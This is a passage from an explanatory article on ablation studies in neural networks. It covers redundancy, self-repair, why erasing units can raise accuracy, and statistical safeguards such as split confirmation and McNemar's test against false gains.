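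A simple version of their argument starts with a unit that has activation *u* and an outgoing weight of 1, so it contributes *u* to the output. There are several ways to add another unit without changing that contribution:

- Give the new unit the same activation *u* and an outgoing weight of 0. It is a copy of the old one and can also be dropped.
- Give it an unrelated activation and an outgoing weight of 0. It can be dropped, but it is not a copy.
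- Give it the same activation *u*, change the old weight to 50.5 and set the new one to −49.5. The units are copies, but neither can be dropped.

With the last pair, when *u* is 2, the contributions are 101 and −99, which add up to 2 as before. Erasing the first unit leaves an output of −99, and erasing the second leaves 101. To remove the duplicate without changing the output, someone would have to delete one unit and reset the other's weight to 1. Erasure alone can't reveal this redundancy because it leaves the weights unchanged, but the activations can, since one unit's values exactly predict the other's.

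Casper and colleagues measured both properties in image classifiers whose layers had between a quarter and four times the usual number of units. For prunability, they estimated how many randomly chosen units they could erase before more than 20% of the network's answers changed. This differs from measuring accuracy because changes from wrong to right also count. For linear redundancy, they used principal component analysis to find the smallest number of weighted mixtures of units that reproduce nearly all the variation in a layer. If 60 mixtures capture 95% of the variation in 100 units, they count 40 units as redundant.

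In almost every experiment, doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Which kind increased more depended partly on the size of the random initial weights. As the networks got wider, those that started with small weights mostly gained prunable units, while those that started with larger weights mostly gained redundant ones. An experimenter who only erased units would underestimate the spare capacity of the networks that started with larger weights.

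Networks trained on random labels also developed more of these units as they got wider. So redundancy does not guarantee that a network has learned a general rule, even though Morcos and colleagues found that memorising networks lost accuracy sooner as units were erased.

The 95% threshold measures variation in the activations, and the remaining 5% may include something the network relies on. Linear redundancy is therefore a good reason to test a group of units, but the test is still necessary before removing them.

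### Information spread across a whole layer

Sometimes almost any large enough sample of a layer's units contains what a task requires, even though no unit is a copy of another. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, call this *diffused redundancy*. They kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer of networks trained on ImageNet, then trained a new linear classifier on those units for a different task. For ResNet50, a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 units gave an accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 5% of the whole layer's.

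The table shows how much of the layer could be discarded at random while still reaching 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The tasks are to classify photographs into the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, 102 kinds of flower, and 37 breeds of pet.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
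| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The tasks with about a hundred classes needed more units, which suggests that redundancy depends on both the network and the task. ResNet50 had many redundant units when recognising pets but few when recognising flowers. Different random samples of the same number of units gave very similar results, so the information was not concentrated in a particular group of units.

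Nanda and colleagues explain this by comparing random units with principal components, the mixtures of units that capture the most variation in the layer. Above a certain number *k*, a random set of *k* units gave about the same accuracy as the top *k* components. The redundancy decreased sharply when they narrowed the layer and retrained the network, but training intended to make the units less correlated did not remove it. They also warn that using only part of a layer can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes, which the overall accuracy would hide.

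The experiment shows that the information is available in many subsets of the layer, but not that the network's own output layer could use any of them without adjustment. The experiment fitted a new classifier to each subset, whereas erasure leaves the old weights in place, so ResNet50 might not keep working if someone erased 80% of the layer.

### Self-repair in language models

Erasing A in the three-unit network doesn't change what B contributes. In language models, however, an erasure can cause later parts to change their output within the same forward pass, an effect called *self-repair*.

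In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that erasing one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which would have been an obvious explanation. They also found that late MLP blocks tended to lower the score of whichever token was most likely. Rushing and Nanda studied the effect further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), and other researchers have also reported it in attention layers.

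Self-repair can make a component's importance score too low. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the margin, and a later block subtracts 1 whenever the attention layer has raised the margin, so together they contribute 2. If the experimenter erases the attention layer, the later block no longer subtracts anything, and the margin falls by 2 instead of 3. If the experimenter also holds the later block at its original activation, the margin falls by the full 3. The difference of 1 is the amount of self-repair.

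The interaction of these two parts is also +1. Erasing the attention layer lowers the margin by 2, erasing the later block raises it by 1, and erasing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − 2 + 1. But the later block has no copy of the attention layer's information. It normally opposes the attention layer's effect, and it stops doing so when that layer is erased. A positive interaction can therefore come from either a backup or a loss of opposition, and the experimenter has to look at how the later activations changed to tell which.

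Rescaling alone can produce some compensation. Transformers usually rescale the running total of their layers' contributions to a standard size before computing the answer. Suppose the erased part contributes 3 in one direction, everything else contributes 4 at right angles to it, and each adds its length to the correct answer's margin. The total has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the two contributions add 0.6 and 0.8. Without the erased part, the rest adds 1.0. The margin therefore falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, even though the other parts' contributions before rescaling are unchanged.

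A related pattern appears in undamaged models. Each layer of a transformer adds a list of numbers to a running total. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of these additions on about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

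A similarity of −0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance, because these lists contain thousands of numbers and the similarity between two unrelated lists of that length would almost never fall below −0.1. If both additions are equally large, −0.2 means that the next layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous layer added. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the earlier layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction to match.

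So erasing a layer should also remove the correction the next layer would have made to it. Some of what looks like repair after an erasure may therefore be the absence of this routine correction. Patrawala and colleagues treat their finding as distinct from self-repair because it occurs in ordinary runs, when nothing has been erased. The opposition was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so erasure results from GPT-2, which is often used for these experiments, may not carry over to newer models in this respect.

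These studies examine whole layers, which change the running total far more than a single hidden unit does. A low score for one unit is therefore weaker evidence of self-repair than a low score for an attention layer. In either case, recording the later activations during the erasure would show whether self-repair occurred.

### When another input takes over after retraining

A high score can also be misleading. Li and colleagues erased single dimensions of the word vectors that fed their tagging networks. With GloVe, a popular set of vectors, dimension 31 was far more important than any other on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, importance spread across most of the remaining dimensions.

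The values of both dimensions correlated with word frequency, more strongly for dimension 31. The table shows how well the retrained networks labelled parts of speech and predicted word frequency.

| GloVe dimensions removed before retraining | Part-of-speech accuracy | Error in predicting word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.349 |
| 31 | 0.915 | 0.355 |
| 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.413 |

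The taggers did not get worse after losing the two inputs that had dominated their decisions. The change in their accuracy is too small to count as an improvement, because retraining alone can shift a result by that much. On a smaller task, judging the sentiment of words, accuracy fell from 0.857 to 0.818, then rose to 0.860 as the same dimensions were removed.

Retraining makes this a different test from joint erasure. The original network depended heavily on dimension 31, so the dimension's high score was correct for that network. Tagging itself did not require dimension 31, because a network trained without it could get enough information from other dimensions. For predicting word frequency, removing dimension 31 alone barely affected the error, since dimension 26 was still available, but removing both raised the error by 18%.

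## Why removing a unit can raise accuracy

Erasing a unit changes accuracy only on examples where the network's answer switches between right and wrong. On a test of *n* examples,

change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct answers broken) / *n*

Erasing unit C corrected the three-unit network's answers on examples 3 and 4 but made its answer on example 5 wrong, so accuracy rose by (2 − 1)/5. Changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy.

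Erasing a unit in an accurate network can break many more answers than it can fix. The digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied misclassified 536 of its 10,000 test images, so an erasure could fix at most 536 errors but could break up to 9,464 correct answers. Random changes are also more likely to hurt than help, because any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer that changes at random to another of the ten digits has only a one-in-nine chance of becoming right. A real gain in accuracy therefore needs a more specific explanation than random disturbance.

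Whether an erasure raises accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the test. If the intact network's accuracy is *p*, and an erasure fixes a share *f* of its errors and breaks a share *b* of its correct answers, accuracy changes by *f*(1 − *p*) − *bp*. If *f* is 20% and *b* is 10%, accuracy rises by 5 points on a test where the intact network scores 50%, but falls by 4 points on an easier test where it scores 80%.

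### A limit on gains in the last hidden layer

Once a classifier's training has reached a minimum, setting a unit in its last hidden layer to zero cannot lower the loss on the training data.

To see why, let a_k be the activation of unit *k* in the last hidden layer and v_kc its outgoing weight to class *c*. The score for class *c* is z_c = Σ_k v_kc a_k + b_c. For an example whose correct class is *y*, the loss, also called the *cross-entropy*, is then

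ℓ = ln(Σ_c e^(z_c)) − z_y

The proof has four steps:

1. The first term of ℓ is a convex function of the scores and the second is linear, so ℓ is convex in the scores.
2. With the earlier layers fixed, the scores depend linearly on the outgoing weights and biases. The average training loss L is therefore convex in those weights and biases.
3. At a minimum, the slope of L is zero in every direction. A convex function never falls below its tangent, which is flat here, so no other choice of outgoing weights gives a lower L.
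4. Setting unit *k* to zero has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, which is one such choice. L therefore cannot fall.

The argument also applies to erasing several units in the layer together. It also applies to replacing a unit with a constant, which is equivalent to changing only outgoing weights and biases.

Many networks train with *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps weights small. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, the slope of L with respect to each outgoing weight at the minimum is −λv_kc instead of zero. Following the tangent from there to zero gives

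L_erased − L_intact ≥ λ Σ_c v_kc²

So with weight decay, erasing a unit must raise the training loss by at least this amount, unless its outgoing weights are already zero. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the loss.

The gradient-based search therefore can't single out harmful units in the last hidden layer when the network is at a minimum. There, a unit's first-order estimate, averaged over the training data, is zero without weight decay and λ Σ_c v_kc² with it, so it is never negative. In the three-unit network, C had an estimate of −1.320, so the network's outgoing weights were not at a minimum for those five examples.

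If erasing a unit in this layer seems to help, there are three possible reasons. Training may have stopped early, and more training could achieve the same improvement without removing the unit. The test may use new data, which the proof doesn't cover. Or the test may measure something other than the training loss.

Erasing a unit can raise accuracy even if it increases the loss, because training minimises the loss rather than maximising accuracy directly. Suppose there are three examples with two possible answers each. An erasure raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.45 to 0.55 on two of them and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4 on the third. The network gets one more example right overall, but the total loss rises by 0.41. If the network was trained with dropout, an erasure can also lower the loss itself, because training minimised the average loss with random units missing rather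 than the loss of the whole network used in testing.

Some networks never reach an exact minimum of the loss. If the last layer can separate the training classes perfectly and there is no weight decay, the loss keeps shrinking towards zero as the weights grow. Erasing a unit can then lower the loss by at most the small amount that remains.

Earlier layers have no such guarantee because their outgoing weights affect the scores through further functions, so the loss is not convex in those weights. At a local minimum of the loss, small changes to the weights cannot lower it, but setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero is a large change and could lower it. In transformers, the proof does not cover even the last MLP block, because the model rescales its running total before computing the scores.

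### Gains on one class at the expense of others

Erasing a unit can help one class while greatly reducing overall accuracy. In the digit classifier, erasing unit 3 in the first hidden layer lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, the largest gain on any digit from erasing one unit in that layer. The network classified about 51 more of the 892 fives correctly, but about 2,590 fewer of the other digits.

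Meyes and colleagues suggest that training led the network to misclassify a small number of digits because this let it classify a much larger number correctly. That seems a sensible tradeoff on a test with roughly equal numbers of each digit. If the rates stayed the same, erasing unit 3 would raise overall accuracy only on a test where fives made up more than about five-sixths of the digits.

Accuracy on a single class can also rise simply because the network predicts that class more often. A network that answered "5" to every image would get every 5 right. If unit 3 normally lowers the score for "5", erasing it makes the network give that answer more often, so it correctly classifies some fives it previously missed but also mistakes other digits for fives. Counting how often the network answers "5" before and after the erasure would show how much of the gain comes from this.

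Meyes and colleagues also tested whether erasing filters could improve VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each filter in a layer, they erased that filter along with the filters most similar to it, up to 10% or 25% of the layer. They report that some of these erasures raised *top-1 accuracy*, the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked class is correct.

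Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They averaged the accuracy drops in each layer and subtracted one standard deviation, and in some layers the result was below zero. But drops of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 points have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so the same calculation gives −2 even though no erasure helped. They also erased filters by zeroing weights and biases in a network with batch normalisation, which may not have reduced the filters' outputs to zero.

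They also found gains on some individual classes, measured by how often the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring choices. These gains were larger after smaller erasures and in layers that mattered little overall. With only 50 validation images per class, one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, so the small gains are hard to interpret.

### Reliance on a misleading cue

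A network can learn a cue that usually indicates the right answer and then rely on it where it indicates the wrong one. Some of the clearest examples come from erasing words in the input, which is only analogous to erasing hidden units but makes it easier to see what went wrong.

In a 2016 study, Li and colleagues trained a network that reads a sentence from a film review in both directions and assigns it one of five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. Deleting certain words made the correct label more likely. The strongest case was "revelatory", in a negative sentence that called a film flat but praised one performance. The word scored −0.90, which under the sign convention in their tables means that deleting it cut the loss by 90%. A cut that large would, for example, raise the probability of the correct label from 1% to 63%.

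Li and colleagues identified four situations in which words like this misled the network:

- The word describes the film's story or subject, not its quality. In one positive review, "shame" is an emotion that the film evokes.
- The context reverses the word's usual meaning, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is strong praise.
- The sentence is ironic or describes something that isn't happening, as in "i should be enjoying this".
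- The word belongs to a concession. "Revelatory" is an example, and so is "pleasing" in a review that goes on to call the film mostly routine.

Deleting "revelatory" helps with that sentence, but the word probably indicates a positive opinion in most reviews. A hidden unit that responds to praise would lower accuracy on these sentences and raise it on many others. Erasing the unit would raise average accuracy only on a test where praise misleads the model more often than it helps, which is most likely when the test data differ from the training data.

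A network's use of a cue may depend on very few hidden units. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes networks trained on data in which a misleading cue often accompanies the right answer. Setting one to three carefully chosen units to zero could strongly affect accuracy on minority groups (the rare, atypical examples) while barely affecting accuracy on the majority. Overall accuracy would show little of this effect, as it did when the bed unit was erased.

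Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, attribute errors in more recent language models to misleading cues. They used integrated gradients on ten examples of a task to find the hidden units that most strongly supported the model's top answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They then set the most influential units in a single layer to zero. They chose the layer and the share of units to erase by trying every layer with shares from 5% to 40% and keeping the combination that was most accurate on the same ten examples.

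These erasures are large, since each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in its MLP block and even 5% is about 700 units. The table shows accuracy on the test questions before and after the erasure.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (NLI) | 59.3 → 61.0 | 66.7 → 69.6 | 65.7 → 70.5 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |
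| Sentiment, two labels (SST2) | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
| Sentiment, five labels (SST5) | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| Causes and effects (Balanced COPA) | 88.8 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 95.4 | 96.8 → 97.4 |

Accuracy rose in every case. For Llama on BoolQ, it rose by 7.2 points, so the erasure corrected about 230 more answers than it made wrong, out of about 3,270. The result was fairly stable across five random choices of the ten examples, with a mean accuracy of 82.9% on BoolQ and a standard deviation of 0.65 points.

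Erasing random units barely changed accuracy, which stayed the same to two decimal places in 12 of the 18 comparisons. This shows that the choice of units mattered, but the comparison is weak because random units had so little influence. Erasing other influential units would have been a better test of whether the selected ones had some special fault.

Ali and colleagues argue that the erased units relied on patterns specific to one dataset, such as a keyword that often appears with a particular answer. This is possible, but they selected units for their influence and did not identify the cues. With Llama on BoolQ, erasing anywhere from 10% to 35% of the layer kept accuracy above 80%. A general shift in the model's answers would explain such a wide range at least as well as the removal of one bad cue.

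Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the removed units led the model to wrong answers. Finding the units with ten examples that the model got wrong gave a lower BoolQ accuracy (79.8%) than using ten that it got right (85.3%). On the two-label sentiment task, using examples that the model got wrong reduced accuracy to 87.5%, below the intact model's 88.9%. If the explanation were right, the examples that the model got wrong should have been good for finding these units.

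Ali and colleagues suggest that errors have many causes, so wrong answers are a poor guide to any one cause. But the result for correct examples is also strange. If these ten examples also determined the layer and the share of units to erase, as in the main experiments, the search had no errors to fix. At best it could find an erasure that kept all ten answers correct, yet using correct examples produced the largest gain on BoolQ.

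### Fitting wrong labels in the training data

Training data often contain mistakes, and a unit may help the network reproduce them. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, studied this using an arithmetic task with a known rule. The network had to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, some of which they had given a random wrong answer, and tested it on other pairs with correct answers.

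Their network had only one hidden layer, so the convexity argument applies to it. When the training loss is at a minimum, erasing units cannot lower it, and that loss includes the wrong labels. But the same change can score differently against the true answers. If a training pair has a false label and erasing units switches the network's output from that label to the true sum, this counts as a new error when scored against the training labels, but as a corrected one when scored against the true answers.

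When a network of this kind learns the rule, its units develop weights that rise and fall in regular waves across the 113 numbers. Liu and Lu used this to rank the units, with the most regular at the top. They also tried a ranking that doesn't require any knowledge of the task:

strength = max|w| × *f*(max|u| + max|v|)

Here *u* and *v* are the unit's incoming weights for the two numbers and *w* its outgoing weights, so the formula estimates the largest contribution the unit could make to any score. They used separate validation pairs to decide how many of the highest-ranked units to keep, and removed the rest.

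Removing the low-ranked units could raise accuracy on the test pairs, particularly when few of the training labels were wrong. So some units did more to fit the wrong labels than to apply the rule. The two rankings worked about equally well.

Keeping every unit but filtering its weights worked much better. Liu and Lu found the strongest wave in a unit's outgoing weights, kept only the wave of the same frequency in its incoming weights, and discarded the rest. This brought test accuracy close to 100%, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The network had learned the rule, but its output didn't show this because it had also fit the wrong labels.

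The comparison suggests that most of the noise was in units that also held part of the rule. Cleaning only the units left after removal recovered less accuracy than cleaning all of them, so the removed units must have held part of the rule too. Erasing a whole unit discards that part along with the noise. The cleaning method avoids this, but it requires knowing in advance that the rule takes the form of waves.

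An earlier study of the same kind of task, *To grok or not to grok* (2023), also removed units starting with the least regular. With 35% of the training labels wrong, removing a significant proportion of the units did not increase the test error. Wider networks needed more units to keep working, but the number needed grew more slowly than the width.

Special training can separate label noise more cleanly. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes a form of dropout that reserves some units for memorising individual examples. The trained networks reproduced almost all the wrong labels in their training data, but only 0.1%, 1.4% and 3.1% of them on three datasets once the reserved units were switched off. More of the memorised labels survived when the other units had more capacity.

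### Suppressing an answer too strongly

Some parts of a language model lower the score of its current top answer. McGrath and colleagues found, for example, that late MLP blocks tend to do this to the most likely token. This can reduce the loss, which is very high for confident mistakes. But if the score falls far enough, a different answer can take first place.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions by choosing the higher-scoring of two answers, and one unit reduces the lead of whichever answer would win without it by 1. On 90 questions, that answer leads by 3 without the unit and by 2 with it, so the model chooses it either way and is right 63 times. On the other 10, it leads by only 0.5 without the unit, and the model is right 6 times. With the unit, the lead becomes −0.5, so the model chooses the other answer and is right only 4 times. Removing the unit therefore raises the total from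 67 correct answers to 69.

With the unit in place, the model gets 67 questions right and has a mean loss of 0.732. Erasing the unit raises the number of correct answers to 69 but also raises the mean loss to 0.921. The unit lowers the loss on the clear questions by making the model less overconfident, and this outweighs the harm it does on the close ones, so training that minimises the loss would keep the unit.

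There is less direct evidence that suppression lowers accuracy in real models. The results on late blocks concern large components and the model's top-ranked answer, which may not be correct. They show that models contain suppression, but not whether erasing it would fix more answers than it breaks. Individual units that lower the probability of the correct answer would be more direct evidence, and Li, Pang and colleagues looked for them in their 2026 study of "good" and "bad" units.

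### Training on text and testing on a task

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in large amounts of text, but researchers often judge them on narrower tasks. A unit may lower the average loss over that text and still favour the wrong option in a multiple-choice test. The convexity argument doesn't rule this out even where it applies, because the test measures something other than the training loss.

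The wording of a test can also create a mismatch. In their BoolQ prompt, Ali and colleagues asked whether the passage contains the answer to the question, but the labels give the answer itself. A model that took the prompt literally would say "yes" too often. An erasure that made it say "no" more often could then raise accuracy without making the model better at understanding passages.

Li, Pang and colleagues tested three models on four multiple-choice tasks: classifying entities (people, places or things), dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. To find the units that hurt performance, they used integrated gradients to estimate each unit's effect on the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones. For each of five questions per task, they summed these estimates over three orderings of the options.

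For each question, they listed the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring units. They discarded any unit that was in the high list for one question and the low list for another, then added up each remaining unit's scores. The 100 units with the highest totals were the good units for the task, and the 100 with the lowest were the bad ones.

They tested the bad units by setting them to zero on 100 other questions, again in three orders. The table gives the increase in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, with the approximate percentage points in brackets.

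| Task | LLaMA 2-7B | Baichuan 2-7B | LLaMA 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of names | 10.0% (6) | 19.1% (13) | 2.7% (2) |
| Phrases | Accuracy fell | 15.7% (8) | 3.8% (2) |
| Sentiment | 24.3% (14) | 32.3% (17) | 0.6% (0.3) |
| Commonsense | 8.9% (5) | 10.0% (7) | 7.6% (5) |
| Average | 10.8% | 19.3% | 3.7% |

The average for LLaMA 2-7B counts the drop in accuracy on one task as zero change, so the true average is lower. For LLaMA 2-13B on sentiment, the gain is one extra correct answer out of 300. The other gains are larger, and most are too large to be explained by a few lucky changes. Interventions on random units changed average accuracy by less than 1% of its original value.

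Doubling the bad units' activations is a useful check because it moves each activation as far as erasure does, but in the opposite direction. Doubling lowered accuracy by an average of 44.6% in LLaMA 2-7B, 28.9% in Baichuan 2-7B and 26.0% in LLaMA 2-13B, so the units did influence the answers in the expected direction. But it lowered accuracy more than erasure raised it, perhaps because a large change in either direction also makes some correct answers wrong.

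Li, Pang and colleagues got larger gains by erasing bad units and doubling good ones at the same time. Accuracy rose by averages of 16.7%, 22.8% and 9.2% in the three models. These figures need more caution because the researchers tried 11 mixes of good and bad units and reported the best. Their appendix describes no separate set of questions for choosing the mix, so part of the extra gain may be luck. The mixes also ranged from only good units to only bad units, so the best mix could hardly do worse than either kind alone.

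The choice of test questions also made gains easier to find. For each task, half of the 100 questions were ones LLaMA 2-7B could answer and half were ones it couldn't. As the earlier example with 50% and 80% accuracy shows, an erasure can help on a test with so many errors and hurt on one with fewer, so the figures don't show what would happen on an ordinary sample of questions. LLaMA 2 and Baichuan 2 are also old models, from 2023, but the results of Ali and colleagues suggest that such gains aren't limited to models of that age.

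Li, Pang and colleagues call the bad units inhibitory and compare them with nerve cells that hold back an action. But a unit gets a low score whether it makes the correct option less likely or a wrong one more likely. It may be suppressing the right answer, or responding to a misleading cue or the format of the test. In the sentiment task, the fourth option was "not sure", which was never correct. Any unit that made this option more likely would count as bad, even if it had nothing to do with sentiment. Recording each option's score before and after erasure would help to distinguish these cases.

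Some units seem to matter for the answer format or for general ability. Li, Pang and colleagues identified 100 units that appeared in the good or bad sets of more than one task. Adjusting these units to help performance raised average accuracy by 11.2% in LLaMA 2-7B, 18.9% in Baichuan 2-7B and 5.4% in LLaMA 2-13B. All four tasks had the model choose one of four letters, so the shared units may have more to do with choosing letters than with language.

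Other units helped one task and hurt another. In LLaMA 2-7B, the researchers adjusted 500 units to improve commonsense answers, doubling 100 that helped and erasing 400 that hurt. Accuracy rose by 10.7% on commonsense questions but fell by 18.3% on sentiment. When they adjusted 1,200 units for sentiment, accuracy rose by 10.7% on sentiment and fell by 11.8% on commonsense questions. A model trained on all kinds of text has to handle both tasks with the same weights, which could explain why training leaves such units in place.

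One could test for the mismatch directly by erasing only the bad units and measuring the next-token loss on ordinary text. If the loss rose while accuracy on the task improved, the units were useful for what the model was trained to do and harmful only on the task. If the loss fell instead, unfinished training would be a more likely explanation.

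## Checking that a gain is real

Erasing a unit can raise accuracy on a particular test by luck, even if it doesn't improve the network. If an experimenter tries erasing many units and keeps the best result, luck alone will produce a gain that looks convincing.

### How a search produces false gains

Suppose a test has 10,000 examples, and erasing any one unit switches 40 of the network's answers between right and wrong. If the erasure has no real effect on accuracy, each switch is equally likely to fix an error or break a correct answer, so it adds +1 or −1 to the net gain. If the 40 switches are independent, the net gain has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 examples. About 44% of erasures with no real effect will still show some gain.

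The best of 1,000 useless erasures will typically fix 30 errors and break 10 correct answers, a gain of 20 examples, or 0.2 percentage points. A single useless erasure has only about a 1 in 900 chance of doing this well, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 does is about two in three.

| Useless erasures tried | Typical gain of the best one (examples) | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
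| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 350,000 | 28 | 0.28 |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of units tried, but quickly as the test set shrinks. If the same 40 changes occurred among 1,000 examples, the best of 1,000 erasures would gain 2 points. Erasing large groups of units also increases the false gain, because more outcomes change. With 400 changes per erasure, the standard deviation is 20 examples and the best of 1,000 erasures gains about 65 examples.

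These figures assume that the erasures are independent. Different units often affect the same borderline examples, so 1,000 erasures amount to fewer than 1,000 separate attempts, and the false gain is somewhat smaller. But experimenters often also try several layers, group sizes, replacement values and prompts, and each combination is another attempt. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that such choices can mislead researchers who have not said in advance which result would count against their hypothesis.

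In a famous 2009 example of the problem, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, although the model had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes this result, but some false findings are well above chance and can be caught only by comparison with a random network.

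### Choosing on one split and confirming on another

The first safeguard is to divide the examples not used in training into a selection split and a confirmation split. The experimenter searches for units to erase using the selection split, then fixes the unit, the replacement value and the measure before looking at the confirmation split. An erasure with no real effect on performance has an expected gain of zero on new data, however well it did in the search. A real gain will usually shrink too, because the search tends to pick units whose erasure helped partly by chance.

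Retesting only the top-ranked unit can miss a harmful one. Suppose erasing one of the 1,000 units fixes 25 errors and breaks 15 correct answers on average. Its net gain of 10 examples would typically rank it around 60th, behind dozens of useless erasures that scored higher by chance. It is therefore better to retest a shortlist, but each added candidate increases the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of candidates, so with 50 candidates each has to pass at 0.1%.

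The extra gain that Li, Pang and colleagues got from mixing good and bad units still needs this check. Ali and colleagues measured their gains on separate test questions, so a lucky search cannot explain them.

Choosing units and testing them on the same data doesn't always produce a false gain. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) did this, though it amplified units instead of erasing them, and found no sign of improvement. It selected units by their activity in different languages, not by their effect on accuracy, so the selection didn't favor units that happened to raise accuracy by chance. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) also found no significant gains on other tasks from activating or fine-tuning such units, even though earlier work had shown that switching them off made generated text worse.

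### A paired test on the changed answers

The intact and erased networks answer the same examples, so their answers should be compared example by example. The standard method is *McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the *f* errors the erasure fixed and the *b* correct answers it broke, because the unchanged outcomes don't favour either network.

If the erasure has no effect on accuracy, each change is like a fair coin toss. The probability of getting at least *f* fixes is then

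p = Σ C(f + b, k) / 2^(f+b), with k running from f to f + b

where C(f + b, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the changes. This probability is called a *p-value*. A small one means that luck alone would rarely produce so large a gain.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods attempt the same 20 problems. The second method corrects 8 of the first's errors, gets 1 problem wrong that the first got right, and makes no difference on the other 11. If the methods were equally good, each of the 9 differences would be like a fair coin toss. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine tosses, 9 have eight heads and 1 has nine, so the probability of at least eight heads is p = 10/512, or 0.020. Doubling this gives the *two-sided* p-value, 0.039, which also allows for an equally large loss.

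The test doesn't account for how many units were tried. The lucky unit, whose removal fixed 30 errors and broke 10 correct answers, has a p-value of 0.0011, which would be strong evidence if the experimenter had tried only that unit. Among 1,000 useless units, about one should do as well. If removing a unit then fixes 27 errors and breaks 13 correct answers on the confirmation split, the p-value is 0.019. That is reasonable evidence if the unit is the only candidate, but with 50 candidates the p-value would need to be below 0.001.

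Comparing two overall accuracies as if they came from separate tests would hide many real gains. For a network as accurate as the digit classifier Meyes and colleagues studied, the difference between the two accuracies would have a standard deviation of 32 examples out of 10,000. The paired comparison has a standard deviation of 6.3 examples when 40 outcomes change.

Even a paired test needs a lot of data to confirm a small gain. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a formula for the chance of detecting a true difference δ on N examples when a share *s* of the outcomes changes:

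chance of detection ≈ 1 − Φ(t − δ√(N/s))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *t* is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a true gain of 0.1 points with 80% probability takes about 25,000 examples if 0.4% of outcomes change. Failing to confirm a gain on 10,000 examples therefore doesn't show that it was false.

Outcomes can also change without any erasure, because rounding errors can change the text a model generates, even with settings that should always give the same answer. Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions, and 331 outcomes changed, 163 for the worse and 168 for the better. All but three of these changes were in a set of hard mathematics problems. Switching to different processors raised accuracy by 0.53 points on a set of 756 questions. Running the intact network twice, on the same hardware as the erased one, therefore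 helps show how many changes come from noise.

McNemar's test also assumes that the examples are independent. Asking 100 questions in three different orders gives 300 answers that are not all independent. One solution is to combine each question's three answers into one outcome before counting fixes and breaks.

### Random sets from the same layers

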